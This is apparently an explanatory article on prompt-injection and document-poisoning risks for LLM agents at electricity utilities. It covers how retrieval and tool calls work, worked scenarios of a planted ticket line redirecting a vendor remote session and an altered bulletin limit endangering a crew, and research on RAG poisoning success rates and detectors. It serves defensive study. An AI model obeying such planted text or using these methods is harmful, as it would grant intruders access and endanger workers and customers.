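# Security of AI agents that read utility manuals and can request maintenance or access

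## What an operations agent is and where it sits in a utility

An operations agent is an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers staff questions from a utility's own documents and can call software tools to request or start work. Electricity, gas and water utilities hold large collections of equipment manuals, switching procedures, vendor bulletins and fault records, and technicians spend time searching them for the right page. Some utilities and their suppliers are now building assistants that find the page and then take the next administrative step, such as raising a work order or requesting entry to a site. Combining these two functions creates a security problem because many people can write to the documents the agent reads. If the model treats a passage in one of those documents as an instruction (prompt injection), it may start an action that the passage's writer had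 no right to start.

### Office systems and control systems

Utilities use two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing, records and planning. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and controllers that monitor and move physical equipment. NIST, the American standards institute, also counts systems that control entry to buildings as OT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), so a substation's badge reader is classed as OT along with its circuit breakers.

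A fault can do more harm in OT than in IT. The main risk in IT is a delay to business, and staff can usually restart a failed server. In OT the risks include loss of life, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. OT equipment also lasts longer, about 10 to 15 years compared with three to five for an office computer, and support often comes from a single vendor. This helps explain why a good search tool is appealing, since the manuals are old and the people who knew them have retired, and why so many outside firms need access to the equipment.

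Engineers use the Purdue model to describe how a utility's control systems relate to its business systems. The model has numbered levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business network at the top.

| Level | Function | Example at an electricity utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | A sensor that measures the oil temperature in a transformer |
| 1 | Local controllers | A remote terminal unit, the small computer in a substation that reads sensors and operates breakers |
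| 2 | Local supervision | A SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), through which an operator watches and commands equipment |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | A historian, the database of past measurements |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The maintenance system that holds tickets and work orders |

Language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from lower levels, according to joint guidance on AI in OT led by CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies. Machine learning at levels 0 to 3 mostly uses older, predictive models, such as one that flags an unusual vibration.

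Firewalls are supposed to keep the levels apart. NIST advises utilities to allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so a level 4 machine cannot connect directly to anything at level 2, 1 or 0. In a utility that follows this advice, an operations agent at level 4 has no network path to a breaker. It can still affect equipment through people who act on its requests. A work order sends a crew to a substation, and a switching proposal goes to an operator who can command the breaker from level 2. Firewalls filter traffic between machines, so they cannot stop an authorised person from carrying out a properly formed request.

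### How a utility authorises work

Maintenance usually begins with a ticket, a record that reports a fault or asks for work. An operator, a contractor or a monitoring program can open one, often in free text, without anyone's approval. A planner then turns the ticket into a work order, which names the asset, the job and the date. A maintenance supervisor or someone of similar rank releases the work order to a crew.

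A technician or vendor can do some work without a visit by connecting to the device through a remote session, which the equipment's owner or a shift supervisor would normally approve. NIST recommends that the access software authenticate the person, open the connection when the work starts, log what happens and close the connection as soon as the work ends. It also recommends that the owner be able to schedule, authorise and audit both on-site and remote repairs.

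A released work order gives the crew a job. It does not make the equipment safe to touch, and for that the crew needs a clearance, the system operator's confirmation that named equipment is isolated for a named person to work on. (The system operator is the control-room employee in charge of the network.) OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from the American workplace-safety regulator, sets out six steps for power lines:

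1. The field worker in charge of the clearance formally asks the system operator to de-energise the line.
2. A qualified person identifies every source that could feed the line, including from the far end. Staff open those points in the proper order and disable them, and the operator tags them.
3. The operator has the crew lock any switch that outsiders could reach.
4. The operator disables devices that would restore power automatically, and sets remote-controlled switches to local control.
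5. The operator notifies the worker in charge, and the crew tests that the line is dead.
6. The crew connects the line to earth.

If any required step is missing, the crew must treat the line as live. On jobs without a system operator, the person in charge on site takes over the remaining steps.

Snohomish County PUD's *Switching and Clearance Procedures* (2024) describes the same roles at a distribution utility in Washington State. A worker files a switching request, normally 48 hours ahead for a clearance. The system operator prepares and checks a switching order, which lists the devices to open, close and tag in sequence, and then directs each step. With listed exceptions, such as equipment at 600 volts and below, nobody may operate a device without an order from the system operator or the equivalent person at a generating station. Before entering an energised substation for work that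 could affect its devices, employees must notify the system operator, who checks for existing clearances. If the new work could affect one, the operator refers the employees to the clearance holder, who decides whether the work can go ahead.

Orders must go by recorded radio directly to the worker at the switch, both parties must give their names, and the worker must repeat the order word for word. BPA's *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2023), the rulebook of a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, also requires staff to be absolutely sure whom they are talking to, though it lets a third party relay the conversation when necessary. Repeating an order catches a mishearing, but it would not catch a wrong step that entered the request two days earlier, at the stage where an operations agent would do its work.

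### From a question to a tool call

Before anyone asks the agent anything, indexing software cuts the manuals and procedures into passages, often of a few hundred words each. A separate model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The passages and their vectors form the document store. When a technician asks why a cooling-fan alarm keeps coming back, the software converts the question into a vector q in the same way and scores every passage vector d against it. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

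sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

A score closer to 1 means a closer match. The software copies the few best passages into the model's input, and the whole procedure is called retrieval. The score measures how similar the subjects are. It doesn't reflect who wrote a passage, who approved it or whether a later revision has replaced it, so designers who care about those facts have to store them separately and filter on them.

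The model's input is one long sequence of text. It contains the designers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and perhaps a ticket. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, give the usual formal description of what happens next. The model treats text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) w₁ to w_T and assigns the series a probability

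p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

which means that each new token depends on all the tokens before it. A sentence in a retrieved manual therefore bears on the output through the same mechanism as the designers' instructions do. Rojas and colleagues add that nothing in this procedure enforces physical or operational correctness. A voltage that a trusted solver computed and a voltage that the model guessed look equally fluent on the page, and for that reason they want solvers to produce the numbers and a separate check to pass them before an operator sees any.

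The model acts by emitting a tool call, a structured command that names a tool and supplies its input values. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an agent that makes tool calls in a loop to assess whether a new generator or load can safely connect to the grid. The program sends the model the conversation and the specifications of eleven tools. If the reply contains tool calls, ordinary code runs them, adds the results to the conversation, and sends it back to the model for another reply. The loop runs for up to five rounds and ends earlier if the model answers in plain words. Because each result becomes input to the model's next choice, a wrong value returned in round one can affect the command issued in round two.

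An agent can choose the wrong tool even when nobody is trying to interfere. Shamseldein measured 84.0% accuracy in tool selection across 50 test scenarios. The model was DeepSeek-V3, which was already more than a year old at the time, and a current model would probably do better.

Every tool call also runs under an account. The model has none of its own, so the surrounding software logs in to the maintenance or access system with credentials issued by an administrator. The call may carry the identity of the employee who asked, in which case the receiving system applies that employee's permissions. Or it may run under a service account, a login that belongs to the software and whose permissions must cover everything any user might ask for. An agent that works through a queue of tickets overnight has no employee behind it, so designers tend to use a service account. The agent can then use the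 same permissions for a contractor's ticket as for a shift supervisor's question. If someone who lacks those permissions induces the agent to use them, security engineers call the agent a confused deputy.

### From answering to acting

Published research on language-model agents for power grids already covers both functions. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), which is separate from Grid-Mind, describes a conversational agent built at Argonne National Laboratory that passes an engineer's question to established solvers. The agent can find the cheapest safe dispatch of generators, or simulate the loss of each line in turn and rank the outages by severity. It succeeded every time with every language model tested on a standard 118-node sample network. It outputs analysis, and an engineer decides what to do with it.

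In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a planning agent receives a list of violations, such as a voltage outside its limits or an overloaded line, and writes a sequence of actions to fix them. It can change switch positions, deploy batteries or cut customers' load, and is instructed to prefer them in that order. A second agent carries out the plan on a simulated copy of the network. A third reruns the power-flow calculation and either accepts the result or reverses it and asks for a new plan. Zhang and colleagues present the work as an exploration and do not claim it is ready for production. Reversal is much easier in a simulator, which can restore the earlier state exactly. On a live network, closing a switch again restores its position but does not undo what happened to customers or crews in the meantime.

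### An example utility and its five tools

Suppose an electricity distribution utility gives its staff an operations agent with five tools for searching documents, reading tickets, creating work orders, requesting access to assets and proposing switching steps. A technician asks about a transformer whose cooling-fan alarm keeps returning. The agent searches the maker's manual, reads the ticket containing a contractor's notes from the last visit, and creates a work order to inspect the fan controller. It requests a two-hour remote session so that the vendor can read the controller's settings. The transformer must be de-energised for the inspection, so the agent also proposes a switching step to isolate it once a neighbouring transformer has taken over its load.

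All five calls run under a single service account, and the technician's name goes into a comment field. The harm a call can do depends on how far it gets through five stages: reading information, drafting a request, submitting it, approving it and executing it. The agent can perform the first three. People approve and execute requests, except that the maintenance system releases routine inspection orders automatically to save supervisors' time.

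| Tool, from lowest to highest consequence | Stage the call reaches | Who approves | Worst plausible result | What staff can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Reading | Nobody | Confidential material appears in an answer | Nothing has changed on the network, but a disclosure is permanent |
| Read ticket | Reading | Nobody | The same, and free text from many writers enters the model's input | The same |
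| Create work order | Submitting | Maintenance supervisor, or nobody for routine inspections | A crew does the wrong job, or does it on the wrong asset | They can cancel the order until the crew starts |
| Request access to an asset | Submitting | Shift supervisor | The wrong person gets into a substation or a controller | They can revoke access in seconds, but may not find every change made during the session |
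| Propose a switching step | Drafting | System operator | Customers lose supply, or a line becomes live while people work on it | They can often restore supply quickly, but an injury may be permanent |

The switching proposal has the most serious potential consequences, although the call only puts a draft on an operator's screen. If a utility ranked its tools by how few people stand between the call and the effect, the access request would rank above the switching proposal, and the routine work order would also be a concern. With automatic release, submitting a routine work order also approves it, so the call that creates the order also dispatches the crew. That setting is in the maintenance system and doesn't change the agent's list of tools, so a review of the agent alone would miss it.

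## How an altered manual or ticket can set off a privileged action

When an agent reads a cooling-fan ticket, the contractor's notes reach the model in the same input as the designers' standing instructions. The model has no separate channel for instructions, so it can treat a sentence in the notes as one. Several other failures, most of them outside the model, must also occur before that sentence can trigger a privileged action, which only authorised roles may start.

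### One sequence for instructions and data

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider leaves text where a model will later find it and so steers the model's conversation with somebody else. Earlier work had treated the person typing as the attacker. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat followed instructions placed in the hidden comments of a web page that a user had open beside the chat. In another, a test assistant saved part of the hostile text to its long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the previous conversation, and then it followed the hostile text again. Both systems used GPT-4, and the best current models resist crude versions of these attacks much better.

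The paper also classifies the ways such text arrives, and each has a counterpart at a utility. An attacker can plant the text in a document and wait for the system to retrieve it, which can work even on an offline system that searches only its owner's files. An attacker can also send it, as a customer sends in a fault report. A technician can paste it from a vendor's email without reading it closely. Or a short, harmless-looking note can direct the model to a longer text elsewhere.

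All of these work because of how the model computes. At each layer, it updates its internal vector for a position c in the text by taking a weighted sum over the positions up to that point, an operation known as attention. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split that sum into the trusted positions T and the untrusted positions U:

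h̃_c = Σ_{j∈T} α_cj W h_j + Σ_{j∈U} α_cj W h_j

Here h_j is the vector at position j, W is a matrix fixed in training, and α_cj is the weight that position j receives. Both sums use the same matrix, and in a standard model every weight is above zero. If the model starts to write a tool call from position c, the retrieved manual has therefore contributed to that call. This influence is necessary because an agent whose tool calls ignored the manual would be useless.

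The model might still learn to tell from the vectors which text is trusted. Pant and colleagues treat this as a guessing problem. If trusted and untrusted text turn up equally often, the best possible guesser errs with probability

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of vectors are distributed identically to 1 when they do not overlap at all. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. They conclude that nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect prevention. The proof assumes that the vectors in the deeper layers overlap, which they support by pointing to successful attacks and do not derive. It also leaves room for a very low error rate, because it rules out only a guarantee. And it excludes systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead.

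Designers mark retrieved text with delimiters or role labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a more thorough attempt, which trains a model on typed blocks so that it carries out an instruction only when an explicit call names both the instruction and its data. This training may lower the error rate substantially, but the block markers are still text that the model has been trained to follow, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

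### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL injection is an older, similar problem. An attacker types database commands into a form field, such as a box for a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately, so the database engine never interprets the surname as a command.

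In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people to expect an equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no comparable difference to enforce. He therefore thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection, and proposes that they treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

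To judge impact, he says, designers should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The example utility should therefore plan as though anyone who can write on a ticket could use all five tools. If the organisation can't accept the risk that remains after its safeguards, he says, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He also cites a rule from a public discussion between two developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a customer's fault report would then lose the power to request access to a substation. The rule is attractive, but it removes much of the reason for building an agent that acts on tickets.

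Utilities already live with human error, but a model that obeys the wrong text once in ten thousand times poses a different risk because an attacker can look for the wording that succeeds. David C argues that blocking known bad phrases fails because an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. He also sees some benefit for defenders, since an attacker who has to refine an attack will probably leave failed tool calls in the logs.

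### The five links, and who can write the first

An altered document or ticket leads to a privileged action only if all of the following happen:

1. Someone puts the text into a source that the agent reads.
2. The passage enters the model's input.
3. The model acts on it.
4. The receiving system accepts the tool call.
5. Nobody stops the request before it takes effect.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists the untrusted channels in a control centre as equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, alarm annotations and compromised retrieval records. For the example utility, the possible writers might be those listed below. Practice varies, so a real utility would need to check its own systems.

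| Source | Who can write to it | What stands between the writer and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer fault report | Anyone with a telephone or a web browser | A call handler or web form, which copies the words into a ticket |
| Ticket notes | Staff, contractors and vendors' engineers | A login, with no approval of the text |
| Automated alarm note | Monitoring software, and anyone who can set a device name or message that the software copies | Usually nothing |
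| Vendor manual or bulletin | The maker's staff, and whoever controls the maker's website or mailbox | A document controller, who checks the title and revision but perhaps not every figure |
| Internal procedure | The utility's engineers | Review and sign-off before issue |
| Passages in the document store | Administrators of the store | Nothing, once indexing has copied the text |

An intruder on the business network can write as any employee whose login they have stolen. With an administrator's login, they could alter the indexed passage but leave the original file untouched, so an engineer who opened the PDF would find nothing wrong.

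Alarm notes are easy to overlook as a route for attack because no person writes them. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes the same weakness in office security logs, where the monitoring system records text from an attacker's activity in fields that a model later reads. The attacker therefore doesn't need to plant a document. An OT alarm that copies a free-text label from a controller could also pass an attacker's text to the agent.

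There is some reason to expect such attacks. *Prompt Injections* (2026), a Center for Internet Security white paper for American state and local governments, cites public reports that attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way into systems and networks. In T&D World's *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For*, enterprise architect Murali Bisa writes that utilities are deploying language models to query procedures and summarise switching protocols. He adds that the average American rural electric cooperative has an IT department of one or two people. A department that small may not have time to draw up a table like the one above.

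### A ticket that asks for access

Suppose an intruder takes over a contractor's login to the maintenance system and adds a line to the cooling-fan ticket. The line is written like an ordinary site note, with a request that the remote session go to a different vendor account and last two days. The agent already had to request a vendor session for the task, so the line changes only two values in that call.

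The first step, adding text to a ticket, takes an intruder almost no effort because nobody approves ticket text. The utility could block this step by restricting who can write on tickets for important assets, or by replacing free text with fixed fields. Either change would make tickets less useful to the people who rely on them.

The agent opens this ticket by its number, so the whole text enters the model's input without having to rank in a search. A hostile passage in the document store would first have to rank highly for the technician's question. That is harder to achieve, but an attacker can guess that somebody will eventually ask about a cooling-fan alarm. The utility can block such a passage by filtering on approval status or author before ranking passages, provided it has recorded those facts and the attacker can't edit them.

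The least predictable step is whether the model acts on the injected instruction. Training helps, and so can a detector, a separate program that scores incoming text for hostile instructions. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that two detectors built for agents each caught more than 70% of injected instructions on two test sets. But *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that three detectors gave scores near zero to a politely worded instruction inside a longer document, because nothing in it sounded harmful.

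Utility documents are an especially hard case because manuals and procedures consist largely of instructions, such as "isolate the supply", "open the cabinet" and "call the vendor". The agent must report these accurately and sometimes prepare the work they describe, so its designers can't tell it to disregard every imperative sentence. A detector that flagged them all would block most of the manual. An instruction inserted by an intruder resembles hundreds of legitimate ones and is wrong mainly because its author has no authority to make the request.

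The access system then accepts the call, and a shift supervisor has the last chance to stop it. The supervisor sees a request from the usual agent about a real fault, with a real ticket number. The request fails if the supervisor phones the vendor or compares the account with the one on the maintenance contract.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the agent version: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

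Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe how text in an office email can trigger a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent hands that request to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on that the user asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can authenticate the caller but can't detect that a stranger's email caused the call.

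The utility's access system uses role-based access control, which attaches permissions to roles and roles to accounts. When the agent requests a remote session, the system looks up the service account, finds a role that may make such requests, and passes the request to the supervisor without checking the ticket's text. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for decisions about single calls, because one role covers actions that should depend on the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

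Checking the format of the call doesn't help either. A format check can reject a malformed account name, but a well-formed name that belongs to the wrong company passes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes limiting which tools an agent has from deciding whether a particular call, with its specific values, is allowed. Developers often confuse the two. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, read the public code of three widely used agent toolkits and found that all three limited the tools by default and none checked the values against an authorisation policy. At the example utility, such a policy could compare the vendor account with a list of contracted vendors for each asset. The list would have to come from a source the model can't write to, or the same hostile text could corrupt it.

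It might seem enough to drop the service account and run every call under the technician's own login. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) shows what that would fix. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource, the paper's confused deputy occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

so the agent reaches something that its user could not. Using the technician's login removes this mismatch. The intruder's ticket, however, can work without it. If the technician may request remote sessions, both pairs are in R and the test finds nothing wrong, although the intruder who wrote the line has no such permission. To catch that case, the check must know whose text led to the call, and ordinary access systems do not receive that information.

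For the same reason, the audit log looks legitimate afterwards. It accurately records that the service account requested a 48-hour session for a named vendor account on a named transformer, that the comment field carried the technician's name, and that a supervisor approved the request. An investigator would probably start by questioning the technician, who had asked only about an alarm. David C recommends detailed logging, up to the model's full input and output, which would at least preserve the intruder's line. Even then, the investigator would have to infer which of many passages had led the model to choose that account.

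### A bulletin with a wrong limit

The second attack on the same transformer contains no instruction to the model. Suppose the maker's bulletin lets a crew switch off the cooling fans for an inspection while the transformer stays in service, as long as it carries less than 60% of its full rating. Above that, the crew must take it out of service first. If someone changes the 60 to 80 and the transformer is carrying 72%, the altered bulletin would allow the crew to switch off the fans while it stays in service. These figures are invented, and real limits depend on the unit.

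The agent would propose a switching step to isolate the transformer if it read the true limit. From the altered limit, it concludes that the inspection can go ahead with the transformer in service, so it creates a routine inspection order, which the maintenance system releases automatically. A crew then switches off the fans on a transformer that needs them, and works beside it as it heats up.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) distinguishes attacks that plant false claims from prompt injections, which plant instructions. For example, a website that tells a shopping agent to ignore cheaper competitors is using prompt injection. If the website instead falsely promises a 90% refund, the agent may buy there precisely because it is looking for the best price. Experiments can easily blur this distinction. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), models wrote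 work orders and other industrial documents from sources the researchers had tampered with. Attempts to falsify facts succeeded more often than attempts to override the task, but the falsifying texts still contained instructions to replace a true value, so they were prompt injections with a false fact as the goal.

In the bulletin attack, the model follows its instructions, retrieves the right document and applies the limit correctly, so training it to ignore orders from strangers would not help. A capable model might notice an absurd limit or a conflict with another passage, but an attacker would choose a plausible number and could alter the other passage too.

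More fundamentally, a detector of hostile instructions misses the change because it cannot determine from the text alone whether the limit is false. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which studies false statements planted in an agent's memory, states that "falsity is not a property of text that a content scanner has access to". The bulletin's 80% limit could be true of one transformer and false of the unit next to it. Without information about the transformer, a program must give the sentence the same score in both cases, so it either passes the false limit or blocks the true one.

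Schlichtkrull proposes automated fact-checking, in which the agent looks for outside evidence and weighs how reliable each source is. This suits public claims better than equipment limits. Many websites report the price of an airline ticket, but perhaps only the maker knows how much load a particular transformer can carry without fans. If the utility copied its procedure and work-order template from the bulletin, all three documents may agree because they share one origin. Useful evidence would come from the transformer's nameplate, a measurement such as the oil temperature, or a copy of the bulletin obtained directly from the maker. In T&D World, Bisa advises grounding every answer in verified documentation, which reduces the risk that a model invents a limit. This protects against an altered bulletin only if somebody has verified the figures since the last edit.

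The same problem can cause a gate, a check outside the model that a proposed action must pass, to fail. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) defines a shared-evidence failure as a case where corrupted data leads the gate to approve a request that breaks the safety limits. The gates in the paper are programs that check voltages on a distribution network, but a supervisor who opens the bulletin to review the work order can be misled in the same way. The supervisor reads 80% in the bulletin, sees a load of 72%, and agrees with the agent. Their agreement adds no evidence about the transformer because both relied on the same altered figure.

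### Errors that nobody intended

A typing mistake in the bulletin would have led the crew to the same transformer, and distribution records are often wrong even when no one has tampered with them. Xia notes that malicious and accidental changes to network records can look identical, and concludes that a gate has to handle both.

Outdated revisions are probably the more common danger. Two revisions of a procedure share almost all their wording, so their similarity scores will be nearly equal and the older one may rank higher. Indexing can make this worse by separating a passage with the old limit from the cover page that marks the document as superseded. Old tickets can also contain accidental instructions. If a contractor's note from last year asking for vendor access is still in the ticket history, the agent may request access that nobody needs any more.

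An attacker differs from a careless colleague mainly in choosing which number to change. A random error may fall on the safe side or be large enough for someone to notice, but an attacker can pick a value that is both dangerous and believable, then wait for a day with high load. The utility's remedies for honest mistakes, such as withdrawing old revisions from the store and checking limits against an independent source, also obstruct the attacker. Unlike a detector that searches for hostile wording, these remedies also address typing errors, so they are worth the money even if no attack ever comes.

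### How the harms differ

The least visible harm is a leaked asset record. Hostile text could lead the agent to copy relay settings or site details into a work order description that an outside contractor can read. No equipment moves, but the details could help someone plan a later attack. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent can combine several records, each harmless alone, into something sensitive.

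A wrongly granted remote session gives an intruder access to a controller. The harm depends on what the session allows and whether anyone is watching. The intruder still has to use the session, which gives staff some time to notice and cut the connection. They then need to compare every setting with a trusted copy, because the intruder may have changed a value that matters only during the next fault.

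Once the bulletin has been altered, an attacker needs to do nothing more to send a crew to energised equipment. The clearance procedure, which includes a test that the line is dead, protects crews that expect to work on dead equipment. But the altered bulletin classes the job as an in-service inspection, so nobody asks for a clearance. The system operator might still catch the misclassification if the utility requires crews to give notice before entering the substation and the operator asks about the load.

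An unsafe switching step could affect the most people. Rafy gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command names a real line and has the correct format, but it could cut off part of the network or overload the remaining lines. At the example utility, a system operator would review the draft before it became a switching order, whereas the inspection order in the bulletin attack gets no such review.

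### How often the chain completes

Reasoning about mechanisms shows that every link can hold. It gives no figure for how often all five hold in the same attempt. If p₁ is the chance that the hostile text gets into a source, and each later p is the chance that the next link holds given that the earlier ones did, then the chance that one attempt succeeds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Invented numbers can illustrate the ticket example. The intruder can write freely and the agent opens the ticket, so p₁ and p₂ are 1. If the model follows the planted instruction one time in twenty, the access system always accepts the request, and the supervisor approves one bad request in five, then P is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. A hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, since the intruder learns from failures and a rejected request may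 alert the supervisor.

For the altered bulletin, p₁ should be lower, because getting a change into an approved document is harder. But p₃ may be close to 1, because the model is supposed to follow approved documents, and p₅ is exactly 1 if the maintenance system releases the order automatically.

Most published research estimates only part of this product, mainly p₃. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) notes that studies have mainly examined whether an agent can be deceived, and less often whether the deception leads to a real system action. The values of p₄ and p₅ depend on a utility's own permissions, automatic-release settings and supervisors, so even with a precise attack success rate against a model, the utility would not know how often a crew would go out on a false order.

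## Laboratory experiments with altered documents and hostile text

Most published attack rates come from tests of general-purpose systems that read Wikipedia passages or office emails. Some experimenters plant false passages in a document store and count the wrong answers. Others place hostile instructions where an agent with tools will read them and count the harmful actions. None of the experiments below used a utility's documents or permissions, but they are the largest body of evidence on how often models act on text they should have ignored.

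### Planting a false answer among millions of passages

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on a retrieval system that it describes as the first of this kind. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer to it. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the wrong answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add a few passages to the store, but can't read the existing ones or query the model. In the stricter version of the test, the attacker also can't inspect or query the software that ranks the passages.

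A planted passage has to meet two conditions. Let D be the original store, Γ the planted passages, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the k passages that score highest for a question Q. A passage P that carries the wrong answer R must satisfy

retrieval condition: P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ)

generation condition: LLM(Q; P) = R

The retrieval condition requires the planted passage to rank high enough to enter the model's input. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when the planted passage is the only one it has, which makes that answer likely, though not certain, when other passages are present. The two conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer. An earlier attack used strings of random characters that ranked well for many kinds of questions, but Zou and colleagues found that those strings did not lead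 the model to the chosen answer.

The attack success rate is the share of the M chosen questions that the model answers as the attacker wants:

ASR = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On a public set of general-knowledge questions called Natural Questions, the rate was 97% in the stricter test. The store held 2,681,468 honest passages, and the researchers planted five more for each question, which is fewer than two per million. Five older attacks that they ran for comparison all stayed below 70%.

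This result is less surprising than the size of the store suggests, because a planted passage competes with genuine passages on the same subject and hardly at all with the other two million. If the software retrieves five passages, five well-matched planted passages can fill every place, and the model never receives the true answer.

The planted passages contained false statements but no instructions to the model, so they are false content, like the altered bulletin. Zou and colleagues tried two defenses, rewording and a filter based on perplexity (how unexpected a text is to a language model), but neither was sufficient. The filter's failure fits the argument that text alone can't reveal falsity, because a fluent false sentence is no more unexpected than a fluent true one.

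### From five planted passages to one

Getting five extra passages per question into a controlled set of documents would be hard, and researchers soon reduced the number. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks on several sets of questions. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) also uses a single document. A lone document has to rank highly and outweigh both the honest passages retrieved with it and whatever the model learned in training. A model has probably seen the name of OpenAI's chief executive thousands of times, but it has probably never seen the load limit of one utility's transformer, so it would have little prior knowledge to contradict a false figure.

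*ToxicRAG* (2026) keeps the limit of one planted document per question and shows how much the results depend on scoring. It counts an answer as a success if the meaning matches the attacker's target, even when the wording differs. Its retrieval score counts a hit on any planted document, a limitation the paper acknowledges. When an experiment attacks many questions at once, a document planted for one question can therefore count as a hit for another, which may inflate the retrieval score. A utility repeating such a test would want to record, for each question, whether the search returned the passage altered for that question and whether the model used it, so that the utility could tell whether to fix the search or the model.

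Some detection work now examines the model rather than the text. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal vectors it computes while writing an answer. A utility can access these vectors if it runs the model on its own servers, but usually not if it rents a commercial model over the internet. The method also may not carry over to equipment limits. If the signal comes partly from a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, a plausible figure for an obscure transformer may produce no conflict.

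### What changes in a utility's document store

Wikipedia may state the same fact in dozens of places, but the limit for running the example transformer without its fans may appear only in the maker's bulletin and in a procedure copied from it. An attacker who changes the bulletin's 60 to 80 doesn't have to write text that ranks well. The altered passage differs from the original by one digit, so its vector is nearly the same and it will be retrieved for the same queries. The generation condition is also easy to meet, because few other passages contradict the figure.

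The poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can write to the document store, which is the hard part of the attack. Zou and colleagues defend this assumption for Wikipedia by citing an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents, and add that an insider could do the same to a company's private store. At a utility, the share of documents an attacker could edit depends on who has logins to the document system, and it could be far lower for approved procedures than for ticket notes.

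Revision control gives a utility a defence that an open collection like Wikipedia lacks. A new document needs a number, an owner and an approval, so a filter on approval status would remove all five planted passages. The utility can also compare each indexed passage with its controlled copy to find any edits made in the index. This comparison misses a figure that was already wrong when the document controller accepted the bulletin. It also can't check tickets, which have no approved copy, so a store that mixes ticket notes with manuals again gives attackers an easier way to plant text.

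Manuals for similar equipment share most of their wording, which makes retrieval less predictable. Suppose the maker sells the transformer in five variants and the store holds two revisions of each manual. A question about cooling fans that doesn't name the variant will match ten nearly identical passages. If the software retrieves five and their scores are too close to separate them, an alteration in one manual has about an even chance of reaching the model. It might also reach a technician working on a different variant. Filtering by asset number and current revision leaves only one passage, which improves accuracy, but if that passage is the altered one, the model will almost certainly read it.

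Near-duplicates also undermine a natural defence, flagging an answer when the retrieved passages disagree. Genuine manuals often disagree, since one variant may tolerate 80% and the next only 60%, and a limit that rises between two revisions can be an ordinary engineering update. Unless a disagreement check could distinguish the differences the maker intended, it would produce so many false alarms that staff would start to ignore it.

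### How AgentDojo scores usefulness and attack success

Poisoning experiments end when the model gives an answer, so they don't measure actions. To do that, researchers need an agent with working tools and a reliable way to determine what it did. *AgentDojo* (2024) provides both in simulated settings for office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

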